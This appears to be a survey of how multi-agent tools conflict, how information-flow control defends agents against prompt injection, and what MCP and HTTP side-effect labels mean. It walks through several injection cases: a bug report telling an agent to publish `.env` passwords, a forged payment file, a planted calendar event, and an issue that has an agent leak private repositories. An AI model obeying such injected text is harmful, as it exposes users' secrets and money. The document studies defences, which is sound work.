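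Judging every pair is more work, since MuninAI's 45 tools form 1,035 pairs, counting each tool paired with itself. *ParaAgent* (2026) gives a language model the descriptions and required arguments of two tools and asks whether either must finish before the other. The main test is whether one tool needs something that the other produces or changes. That test would miss the conflict between two tools that overwrite the same field, because neither needs anything from the other.

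Another approach, used in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), is for each call to declare its footprint, meaning the data it reads and writes. Two calls commute fully if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. Software can check this for each call's actual arguments, and each tool needs only one declaration. However, the check is conservative and can report a conflict between calls that commute, such as two increments of the same counter.

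Trofimov and Novikov argue that commutativity should be declared on the shared resource, such as a calendar or an account, because no rule given to a single agent can cover what other agents do. The standard labels in the Model Context Protocol have no field for commutativity.

### Agents that share a system

Even calls that commute can produce a bad result together. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 in parallel. Both bookings succeed, and the total of 1,600 is over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

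The airline and the hotel share no data, so the bookings have the same effects in either order, and both orders exceed the budget. If both payments instead came from an account that held 1,500 euros and could not be overdrawn, booking the flight first would leave 600 euros, too little for the hotel, and booking the hotel first would leave 800, too little for the flight. The bookings would no longer commute, but the agent could not overspend.

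Trofimov and Novikov also describe two coding agents that start from the same version of a file and publish incompatible updates without seeing each other's work. The result depends on which agent publishes last. If the updates are reversible, the system can undo one and reapply it on top of the other, but this does not reverse what outsiders have already done in response to the undone update. If the updates are neither reversible nor commuting, there is no general way to repair the result, so something has to control the order beforehand.

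Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured a conflict in a live computing cluster. A faulty update had left several services running a bad version of their software. One agent had to find and repair them. Another had to create a trial copy of one service, using whatever version that service was running. The agents acted in this order:

1. The repair agent listed the faulty services.
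2. The other agent read the service's version, which was still the bad one, and created the trial copy from it.
3. The repair agent fixed the services on its list, which did not include the copy.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad version. If the repair agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the good version. If the other agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found the copy and fixed it.

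The standard for avoiding such failures is serializability, which requires a run to be equivalent to one in which the agents work one after another in some order. The calls don't all have to commute, as long as the result is one that some such order would produce.

Databases usually achieve this in one of two ways. Two-phase locking makes each transaction lock the data it uses until it finishes. Optimistic concurrency control lets transactions run without locks, then restarts any transaction whose data another transaction has changed. Agents work for minutes or hours and read a lot of data, so locks block other agents for a long time and restarts discard a lot of work.

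CoAgent instead ranks the agents at the start and lets them work at the same time. Every tool declares its footprint. If an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has already read, CoAgent notifies that agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. In the cluster, the agent making the trial copy learned that the original service's version had changed, so it corrected the copy's version and kept everything else.

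CoAgent sends notifications only from higher-priority agents to lower-priority ones. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both 8, and one agent sets $x$ to $y/2$ at the same time as another sets $y$ to $x/2$. Both values become 4. If each agent reacted to the other's change, they would keep halving the values forever. With CoAgent, only the second agent, which has lower priority, reacts. It changes $y$ to 2 and stops, which gives the same result as running the agents in priority order.

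When writes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent's repair depends on the kind of write. If the higher-priority agent's overwrite arrives late, CoAgent ignores it, because the other agent's value should replace it anyway. If a late call appends text, CoAgent removes the text that arrived too early and appends both pieces in the right order. Irreversible calls, such as sending an email or making a payment, must wait until all higher-priority agents have finished.

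Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials for each pair and method:

| Method | Speed compared with running one agent at a time | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | only 13% of trials gave a correct result |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | an agent misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 trials |

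CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as running one agent at a time, compared with 1.83 times for optimistic concurrency control. Lyu and colleagues designed every pair of tasks to conflict, so the results don't show how often agents conflict in ordinary use. CoAgent's guarantee depends on each notified agent judging correctly what a change affects. The researchers used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and expect stronger models to make fewer mistakes.

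Agents would still need coordination even if the models were stronger. In the uncoordinated cluster run, each agent acted correctly on what it had seen. *Position* (2026) argues that as the number of agents grows, a conflict becomes almost certain no matter how good the models are.

CoAgent also needs tools that declare what they read and write, and general shell commands don't. Lyu and colleagues therefore added another agent that builds such tools on request. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster maintenance tasks, and the working agent solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent using only shell commands. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the guidance the agent got from the growing list of tools, so this result is evidence for well-described tools more than for CoAgent's way of handling conflicts.

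## Noninterference guarantees for AI agents

Agents that never interfere with each other can still do harm, because every tool call gives information to the service through its arguments and returns an answer that influences what the agent does next. The removal test detects the information given to the service if we choose the service's operator as the observer. It misses the answer's influence because it keeps the agent's later actions fixed.

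Suppose message 7 confirms the mailbox owner's appointment at a heart clinic, and the agent looks up the route by fetching this address:

```
maps.example/route?to=heart-clinic&date=12-march
```

The fetch changes nothing in the mailbox or on the owner's computer, but the map service's operator can find the clinic and the date in its log. *ToolMinimize* (2026) treats a tool's operator as a separate party with its own data policies, and notes that one user request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls.

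Microsoft's documentation for its agent software gives an example of the inward flow. An agent sorts the problem reports ("issues") that people file about a software project. An attacker files what looks like an ordinary bug report but ends with an instruction to read the file `.env`, which holds the project's passwords, and post its contents as a public reply. Reading the report changes nothing in the project. But the model receives the bug description and the instruction as one continuous text, and if it follows the instruction, the passwords become public. This is called prompt injection, where text that the agent should only read as data acts on it as an instruction.

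### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control guards against both flows by attaching labels to data. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records whether the data are trusted. In the simplest scheme, data are public or secret, and trusted or untrusted. Anything computed from several inputs is secret if any input is secret, and untrusted if any input is untrusted. A confidentiality label can also list the permitted readers. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which users A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

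It is hard to tell which parts of a conversation influenced a model's reply, so the usual rule gives the reply the combined label of the whole conversation. Before each call, software outside the model checks the labels. Costa and colleagues use two basic rules:

- A call with serious consequences may run only if the decision to make it, and its arguments, depend on trusted data alone.
- A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is a permitted reader of the data.

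Their system, FIDES, is the basis of an experimental feature in Microsoft's agent software. With its labels, the attack on the bug-sorting agent goes like this:

| Attempted call | Outcome | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | allowed | untrusted, public |
| Read `.env` | allowed | untrusted, private |
| Post a public comment | blocked, because the conversation is private | unchanged |
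| Write to a project file | blocked, because the conversation is untrusted | unchanged |

The checks work even if the model follows the injected instruction. They also block harmless calls. Once the agent has read the issue, it can't fix a typo in a file for the rest of the run unless somebody approves the call.

### What FIDES and CaMeL guarantee

FIDES and CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses tool calls. Both build on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans and calls tools, while a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no access to tools. The quarantined model stores its answers in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

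In FIDES, the planning model repeatedly proposes a call, which the software checks and runs before returning the result. FIDES puts a result in a variable only if showing it to the model would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The model may still open a variable, but then the conversation takes on the variable's label.

Costa and colleagues show that label checks in this loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let $g$ be the effect that one particular sequence of steps has on stored data, and write $d_1 =_L d_2$ if two sets of stored data have the same public part. Then

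$$d_1 =_L d_2 \quad \text{implies} \quad g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

This rules out copying a secret to a public place, but still lets secrets determine the agent's sequence of steps. If the agent opens the calendar only when message 7 mentions an appointment, anyone who can see which tools it calls learns whether the message mentions one. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because they consider full noninterference too restrictive, since it would in effect forbid calls that may write public data after any call that may have read secret data.

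The observer in this theorem sees every change to public data in the tools' storage. The theorem does not cover what someone could infer from the choice and order of calls, timing, or the size of network packets. It also assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation, and that the tools are trustworthy.

CaMeL's planner instead writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, before any untrusted data arrives. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL fixes a flaw in the original pattern. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but text planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's. The plan would stay the same, but the document would go to the attacker. CaMeL therefore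 records where each variable's contents came from and who may read them, and checks a policy before each tool call. For example, it can ask the user before emailing an unknown address.

The design prevents untrusted text from rewriting the planner's program, and every call that runs has passed the policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that run when a tool is called. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that the guarantee means little unless the policies are correct. CaMeL covers any program the planner writes, whereas the FIDES theorem covers one fixed loop. However, CaMeL has no theorem that the system as a whole keeps secret data confidential.

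### The LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove such a theorem for every program in a small language, LLMbda, including programs that have a model write code and then run it. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus. Its state is a conversation with the model, stored as a list of messages, and four operations act on it:

- `send e` adds the value of `e` to the conversation as a prompt.
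- `recv` gets the model's reply and adds it to the conversation. The reply may be code, which then runs.
- `fork e` runs `e`, then restores the conversation as it was before and keeps only the result.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

A program can use these operations to quarantine untrusted data. For example, it can fork the conversation, clear the copy and ask the model about an untrusted email in the copy. When the fork ends, the conversation keeps the answer, labeled "untrusted", but not the email. The Dual LLM pattern is one of many programs that the language can express.

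Every value has a label, and the conversation has the combined label of everything sent in it. The interpreter also tracks the labels of the decisions that led to the current step. Suppose a program tells the model to remember that $x$ is false, sends "set $x$ to true" only if a secret bit is 1, and then asks for $x$. If the bit is 1, the interpreter stops the program at the second message. Marking the conversation as secret instead would not be enough, because when the bit is 0 the program skips the message, so the conversation would stay public and the reply would reveal the bit.

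The main theorem concerns an observer who sees only values whose labels are at or below some level $m$. Write $C_0 \sim_m C_1$ if two conversations look the same to this observer, and $e_0 \sim_m e_1$ if two programs do. The model's replies are random, so let $[\![C, e]\!]_m$ give the probability of each final result that the observer can distinguish, when program $e$ starts with conversation $C$. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program never produces a result. The theorem, called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, is

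$$C_0 \sim_m C_1 \ \text{ and } \ e_0 \sim_m e_1 \quad \text{implies} \quad [\![C_0, e_0]\!]_m \smile [\![C_1, e_1]\!]_m.$$

The full statement also includes a label for earlier decisions, which is the same on both sides. The symbol $\smile$ means "compatible". Two sets of probabilities are compatible if a third set, whose total is at most 1, gives every result at least as high a probability as either of them does. In words, inputs that look the same to the observer lead to the same results with the same probabilities, except for differences that arise because some runs don't finish.

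For example, suppose a program tosses a coin and reports the outcome, but runs forever on tails if a secret bit is 1:

| Secret bit | Heads | Tails | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two rows are compatible because the first gives each result at least as high a probability as the second does. Garby and colleagues first compared only the runs that finish, but that definition turned out to be wrong. It would reject this program because heads makes up half of the finished runs in one row and all of them in the other.

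For programs that always finish, compatible probabilities are equal. Otherwise they can differ widely. For example, a program still has compatible probabilities if it returns "heads" half the time for one secret, "tails" half the time for another, and nothing in the remaining runs. Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average probability of getting no result. A run that stops at a failed label check also produces no result, so the theorem does not cover what an observer learns from a refusal. The model also leaves out response times.

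The proof uses a second way of running programs, which skips a computation as soon as its label rises above $m$. The skipping version never uses hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities for both inputs. Each visible result is also at least as likely in the skipping version as in the ordinary one, because skipping removes some of the ways a program can get stuck. Its probabilities are therefore the third set that compatibility requires.

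For tasks that require an agent to act on untrusted data, LLMbda has an operation, `endorse`, that relabels data as trusted. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of $n$ categories. The program accepts only categories on its list, endorses the result and uses it as the subject of a reply. An attacker who wrote the email can influence which category appears but can't put their own text in the subject line. This gives the attacker at most $\log_2 n$ bits of control.

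Endorsement changes only the integrity label, and a second theorem, insulated noninterference, shows that it preserves secrecy. The observer in this theorem ignores integrity labels and may see all public data, trusted or not. The formula above still holds for that observer, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses. Endorsing the wrong data can therefore let an attacker steer the agent's actions, but it can't leak secrets into public results.

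Garby and colleagues wrote the definitions, the proofs and the interpreter in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. The theorems are about the same interpreter that calls the model. They also prove that the interpreter produces each result with the probability the theory assigns, provided the model's replies follow the assumed distribution. The theorems hold for any code a reply may contain, including hostile code.

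### Results in a simulated bank

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on the banking part, which has 16 tasks with nine attacks on each. They ran every combination three times with each of three models, and two attacks succeeded in the 1,296 runs. They also reran CaMeL on two of the models, with and without its policy checks.

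| Agent and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 75% | 65% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | 75% | 63% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 59% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without checks, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 71% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 72% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with checks, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30% | 0 of 231 |
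| CaMeL with checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41% | 0 of 357 |

Some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not complete, so the totals differ. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its checks, and up to twice as many as CaMeL with them. The figures without attacks come from only 48 runs per row, and their 95% intervals extend about 20 to 27 percentage points either way. The figures under attack are more precise, and Randori still completed more tasks than CaMeL with checks. But Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data, so some of its advantage may come from looser rules. Without endorsement, Randori completed 62.5% of tasks with Qwen3.7-plus and 54% with MiMo-v2.5.

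The checks were also tested less thoroughly than the total of 1,296 runs suggests. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning before reading untrusted data is generally enough to stop it. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including the two failures.

Both failures involved the same task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the file because the task depended on it. Labels record where data came from, so they can't distinguish a forged bill from a real one in the same file.

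### Where tracking stops

A guarantee of this kind covers only the flows that the software tracks. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL. The first involves code that does not run. Suppose a variable starts as "true", and the program changes it to "false" only if a secret balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, and a later step can reveal its value. LLMbda closes this gap with the rule that stopped the conditional message about $x$.

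The second gap is a retry loop outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. When a policy check stops a program, ordinary Python code starts another attempt with fresh labels. Whether a check stopped the previous attempt can depend on a secret, so a single attempt can reveal one bit of the secret and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Randori avoids such a loop by testing and correcting its plan on simulated tools, whose outputs are trustworthy, before it accesses the real account.

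Data can also leave the tracked area through shell commands or storage. According to *Flowsh* (2026), systems such as FIDES and CaMeL track flows in the program that directs the agent, and Flowsh extends the tracking to the shell, where the agent runs commands that read files and use the network. Girrens and Wang address data that persist between requests. For example, an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. Their system, SPA, stores the labels with the data, so the account number is still marked as untrusted on Tuesday.

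The guarantees are also limited by their assumptions about tools. *Agenra* (2026) checks calls with a core whose functions have Lean proofs, but it must assume that tools perform only the effects they declare. LLMbda's theorems treat all data sources as part of the program. Randori's bank fits this assumption because it is a set of LLMbda functions, but a real bank would be outside the proof.

The theorems for FIDES and LLMbda also vary the data instead of deleting calls, so neither guarantees that the mail provider can't detect a call to `peek_message(7)`. Neither theorem treats the company hosting the model as an observer, although that company receives the prompts. CaMeL could reduce what the company sees because, as Willison notes, the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The planner's host would then never see the tools' answers.

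### PACE and SAMOS

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, use noninterference as a yardstick without claiming to achieve it. Their observer sees everything that leaves the agent, byte for byte and in order, including its final answer. Let $E(s)$ be the probability distribution of what this observer sees when the secret is $s$. In a given context, noninterference with tolerance $\delta$ would require

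$$d(E(s_0), E(s_1)) \le \delta \quad \text{for all secrets } s_0 \text{ and } s_1,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the distributions. The same must hold in every context that an attacker could create, so a finite number of tests cannot establish it.

PACE instead builds a graph of the known routes by which data can reach a call. If a route leads from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect, PACE blocks or changes the call to cut the route. It also checks that the user's request authorizes the call's effects. Its certificates do not cover routes missing from the graph. A model can paraphrase a secret or split it between calls, a tool can have effects that its description leaves out, and refusals can also reveal information.

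PACE checks each call just before it runs because an earlier review may be unable to identify a malicious tool. Li and colleagues describe two email add-ons with identical code but different instructions. One has the model fill in a fixed template, and the other has it copy a password into the message. A reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart, so exempting either from later checks would be unsafe.

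Li and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, the most successful group of attacks for each of three models succeeded 0% to 8% of the time against PACE and 0.3% to 36% against CaMeL. PACE also completed nearly as many tasks as an undefended agent. However, the version they tested can restore calls that the route check has blocked, so the certificates do not cover everything it did.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, which labels tools instead of data. Each tool's annotation gives the confidentiality of its sources and destinations. All calls pass through a gateway, which keeps one label for the whole session. In the test case, an issue in a public code repository contains instructions for the agent to collect information from the owner's private repositories and publish it. When the agent reads the issue, the gateway marks the session as public and then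 blocks the agent's attempt to open a private repository.

This rule would also stop the agent from reading a public issue and then fixing private code in the same session, even if the owner wanted it to. SAMOS has no noninterference theorem, and it relies on tools behaving as annotated. A single label is too coarse for a tool that can open both public and private repositories, so the developer has to split the tool in two or make it report which kind it opened.

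### What the guarantees cost

A common objection is that agents with such guarantees complete too few tasks, and several measurements support it. When Girrens and Wang turned on SPA's label checks, no attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, but the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks fell from 53% to 29%. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against agents with policy checks. The ordinary agent completed 99% of banking tasks without checks and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with checks. CaMeL's developers found a much smaller loss across AgentDojo. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports their result as 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

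In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair. In practice, people have to approve many of an undefended agent's actions, but the benchmarks count its tasks as though it could have unlimited approvals, and count the defended agent's tasks only if it needed none. They therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES with knowledge of the policies so that it can plan around them. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without any approval, and reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

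Part of the saving comes from asking users to endorse data instead of approving calls. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job, the endorsement covers it too. The measurements also don't account for people approving the wrong calls. Willison warns that people who face constant requests may start approving everything.

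Rearranging a team of agents can limit how far labels spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Teams with more direct links between agents lost less, because fewer agents had to pass on sensitive data meant for others. But no arrangement prevented all loss, and the researchers conclude that systems also need ways to relax labels.

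How much usefulness an agent loses depends largely on the task. By Costa and colleagues' classification, the right sequence of calls depends on data the agent reads along the way in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. For the other tasks, a planner can in principle work without seeing untrusted text, and much of the loss comes from models that handle variables badly. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger model o1 raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also predicts that CaMeL will lose less usefulness as models get better at planning and writing code. But a better planner can't remove the conflict between usefulness and security when a user asks an agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. The agent can't do the task unless the file is endorsed as trusted, and it may then pay a forged bill.

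## What tool interfaces declare about side effects

Systems such as SAMOS check an agent's calls against labels that a tool's developer wrote. Such labels are much older than AI agents, and web browsers have relied on one since the 1990s. No label in common use explicitly specifies an observer, but each label's definition implies one.

### Safe methods in HTTP

In HTTP, a method is safe if it is essentially read-only. In Fielding's definition, the client does not request or expect a change of state on the server, and reasonable use should cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. GET, which browsers use to fetch pages, is a safe method.

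A server may still change things when it handles a safe request. Most servers log every request, and the log could eventually fill the disk and crash the server. Clicking on an advertisement often charges the advertiser. Fielding counts both requests as safe because the client did not ask for these effects and can't be held accountable for them. The definition therefore depends on whether the client is responsible for an effect, even if others can detect it, as the advertiser can detect the charge. *Safe Methods*, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, reproduces older wording that uses the same reasoning and concedes that nobody can ensure that a GET request has no side effects on the server.

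In a message to a web standards mailing list, Rose suggests that the definition concerns only the client because the client has to judge safety on its own, presumably since it can't know what the server is doing. Rose also warns that people could easily take "state-changing side effects" to include logs.

Suppose the mail server offered `read_message(7)` as a GET request that returns the message text and clears the unread flag, so the owner no longer sees the message in bold. The request can still count as safe if clients expect only the text, because clearing the flag is then the server's responsibility. If the documentation mentions the flag, clients expect the change, and the request is no longer safe.

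The "safe" label exists so that software can follow links by itself. Search engines fetch every page they can find, and some browsers load pages before anyone clicks on them. If an address such as `page?do=delete` triggers an unsafe action, the site owner must therefore disable that action for requests that use a safe method.

### The Google Web Accelerator

Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, describes a result of many sites neglecting this duty. In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing partly by loading pages in advance. Within days, a few customers of the software company 37signals complained that their accounts had disappeared. The company found that the accelerator had been following links that performed actions such as deleting an account.

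Google had tried to avoid such links. Marissa Mayer, who ran its consumer web products, said that the accelerator skipped links containing a question mark, because a link that deletes something would typically have one. This rule would not skip a link such as `/account/delete`. Another user could not stay signed in to his web email and suspected that the accelerator was loading the "sign out" link.

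Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, acknowledged that deletions should technically use buttons, which can send a request that HTTP does not class as safe. But he argued that Google had to allow for the many sites that depart from the standards. Bicking similarly wrote on his blog that unsafe links are as old as the web, and that it was unrealistic to expect people to fix old applications that nobody maintained.

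The links had always been wrongly labelled, but this did little harm while a person had to click on them. It became dangerous when a program began acting on the label automatically, as agent software now does.

### The four hints of the Model Context Protocol

Since March 2025, developers have been able to attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool they offer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP specification calls these labels hints, and the table paraphrases its definitions of them.

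| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment. | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes to its environment. If false, it only adds things. | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect on the environment. | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does. | true |

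A tool with no labels gets the worst-case defaults. `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only to tools that are not read-only. A read-only tool doesn't need `idempotentHint` because a call without side effects is already idempotent.

The specification does not define "environment", and the right label for a tool can depend on what the word covers:

| What "environment" covers | Is `peek_message` read-only? | Is `read_message` read-only? |
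|---|---|---|
| What the agent can detect with these two tools | yes | yes |
| The mailbox | yes | no |
| Everything stored on the server | no | no |

Suppose the developer takes it to mean the mailbox and sets `readOnlyHint` to false for `read_message`. The next label is then hard to choose. The tool does not "only add things", because it clears an unread flag, but "destructive" seems a strong word for a change that the owner can reverse with one click.

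### Hints, guarantees and other tools in the session

The hints were controversial from the start because a server can falsely declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. The protocol's maintainers recounted the debate in a March 2026 post. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how an application could use a flag it could not trust. Another contributor argued that applications should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the Model Context Protocol made every annotation a hint that applications should distrust by default, and let each application decide how much weight to give it.

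The maintainers think hints are useful when there is another reason to trust the server. For example, a company that runs its own servers could let its agents use read-only tools freely and require approval for destructive ones. Most applications trust any server the user has installed. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a tool can reach) to enforce any rule that must hold even if a hint is wrong, such as a rule that a tool can't send data out.

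Even accurate hints can't show how dangerous a tool is, because that depends on the other tools in the session. The maintainers' example is `search_emails`, which is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. They cite what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three is open to attacks like the one on the bug-sorting agent. Researchers demonstrated such an attack by hiding an instruction in a calendar event, on an agent with one tool that read the calendar and another that ran code.

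Two tools that many developers would label read-only are enough to supply all three parts of the trifecta. `search_emails` gives access to private data. A tool that fetches web pages brings in untrusted text and can send data out in the addresses it requests, as with the route to the heart clinic. `openWorldHint` can help an application notice when a session combines a tool for private data with one that reaches the open web.

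A server can't put this information in its own labels, because users often combine tools from several servers. The protocol has also become less flexible because, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections.

A group that includes staff from GitHub, OpenAI, Cloudflare and Microsoft is considering whether labels should be able to change between calls and whether answers should have labels too, according to its charter in the Model Context Protocol documentation. Changeable labels would let a server label `read_message(7)` as read-only once message 7 had been read, and labels on answers would let it mark the text of the message as untrusted.

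### How OpenAI defines "read-only"

OpenAI requires developers to label the tools they submit for ChatGPT, and its automated review can flag labels that look wrong. Its documentation has defined "read-only" in at least four ways:

- OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* allow the label for retrieval, computation or previews that don't modify the environment.
- OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* allows it only when the tool "cannot change state".
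- Another version of the plugin rules from OpenAI allows it if the tool only retrieves or lists data and changes nothing "outside the conversation".
- A version for ChatGPT apps, also from OpenAI, has "outside of ChatGPT" instead.

A tool can satisfy one of these wordings but not another. For example, a tool that saved a note in ChatGPT's own memory would change something outside the conversation but nothing outside ChatGPT. It would also change state, so it would fail the second definition.

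Taken literally, the last three definitions all exclude `peek_message`, because it adds a line to a log on someone else's server. OpenAI can't mean this, because *Build an MCP server* labels its own example, `list_projects`, as read-only and also requires production servers to produce logs. OpenAI's implied observer therefore sees the user's data but not the server's log.

The guidelines are clearer about effects that nobody can see yet. Starting a job or queuing work counts as writing, even if the result appears much later.

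They also treat the company behind a service as an insider. A tool that works only within one private account may set `openWorldHint` to false, even if another company hosts the account. A tool that searches the owner's mailbox would qualify, although the mail provider can log every query.

OpenAI defines "destructive" more broadly than the protocol does. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could reasonably call it non-destructive under the protocol's definition. OpenAI's guidelines class irreversible sends as destructive, along with deleting, overwriting, cancelling and revoking access. They add that being able to undo an action does not by itself make it non-destructive. *Build an MCP server*, however, reserves the label for outcomes that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. Moving a message to a bin from which anyone can restore it might therefore count as destructive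 under the guidelines but not under *Build an MCP server*.

### What servers declare in practice

Trofimov and Novikov measured how developers use the four hints. On 27 July 2026, they copied the protocol's official registry, which listed 18,688 servers. About half could in principle be reached over the internet, and 4,838 of those returned a list of tools, for a total of 98,291 tools.

At first sight the hints are popular: 74.0% of the tools have at least one. But a single publisher supplies 45.0% of all the tools and sets all four hints on every one. The picture changes without that publisher:

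| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A destructive or non-destructive label that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The fourth row is so low because most tools with a `destructiveHint` are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. An application designed to warn users about destructive tools can therefore rarely rely on the hint. If it follows the defaults, it has to treat every unlabelled tool as destructive, including harmless ones.

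Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so the census cannot show whether the servers' declarations are true. It also leaves out servers that run on the user's own computer and more than 4,000 that did not respond.

### Hints compared with judgments about reversibility

One way to check hints is to compare them with somebody else's judgment of the same tools. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, labelled 536 tools from 20 servers according to whether an agent could undo a successful call. They also wrote rules for translating hints into the same five classes:

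| Class | Meaning | Hints that translate to it |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect within a declared boundary | read-only |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state | closed-world, not destructive |
| R2 | A further action can compensate at a known, limited cost | none |
| R3 | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | closed-world, destructive |
| R4 | Irreversible | open-world and not read-only |

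Waghmare and Sufi found comparable hints for 481 of the tools. The translated hints differed from the researchers' own labels for 118 tools, about a quarter, with the hint's class more serious for 85 and less serious for 33. Of the 292 tools with a read-only hint, Waghmare and Sufi agreed that 280 had no effect but classed ten as irreversible.

This does not show that the hints are wrong, because the labels are draft judgments the researchers made with AI help. Sufi later reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings an AI system had proposed, and only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels. The disagreement came partly from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change.

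The review also shows that it is hard to label a whole tool with one effect. The AI system proposed "no effect" for a tool that searches a web page, overlooking an option to save the output to a named file. Similarly, a database query that begins with `SELECT`, the usual command for reading, may call a function that changes data.

Class R1 has an explicit condition about observers. A call counts as restorable only if the system has recorded the earlier state, the agent can write it back, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The third condition is the hardest to check, since a backup of a file doesn't show who has read the new version.

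Restoring the earlier state can also do harm. In one test, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's change. A procedure that merged the versions kept that change. When both had changed the same line, it left the file alone so that somebody could decide.

To examine risk across a session, Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an agent. In 29 runs, an attack succeeded that they could link to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before every write would have stopped the agent at that action in 18 of the 29. A second rule, which also treated web access as a possible leak once the agent had read data, would have stopped it in all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the first. The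 whole improvement comes from treating a web fetch as more than a read. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the replay can't show how it would have behaved after a refusal.

### EffectWorld's four types of effect

In *EffectWorld*, the simulated environment in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, each tool has a declaration that software can check. The declaration includes one of four effect types, a label for idempotence, and a footprint that lists the data the tool reads and writes.

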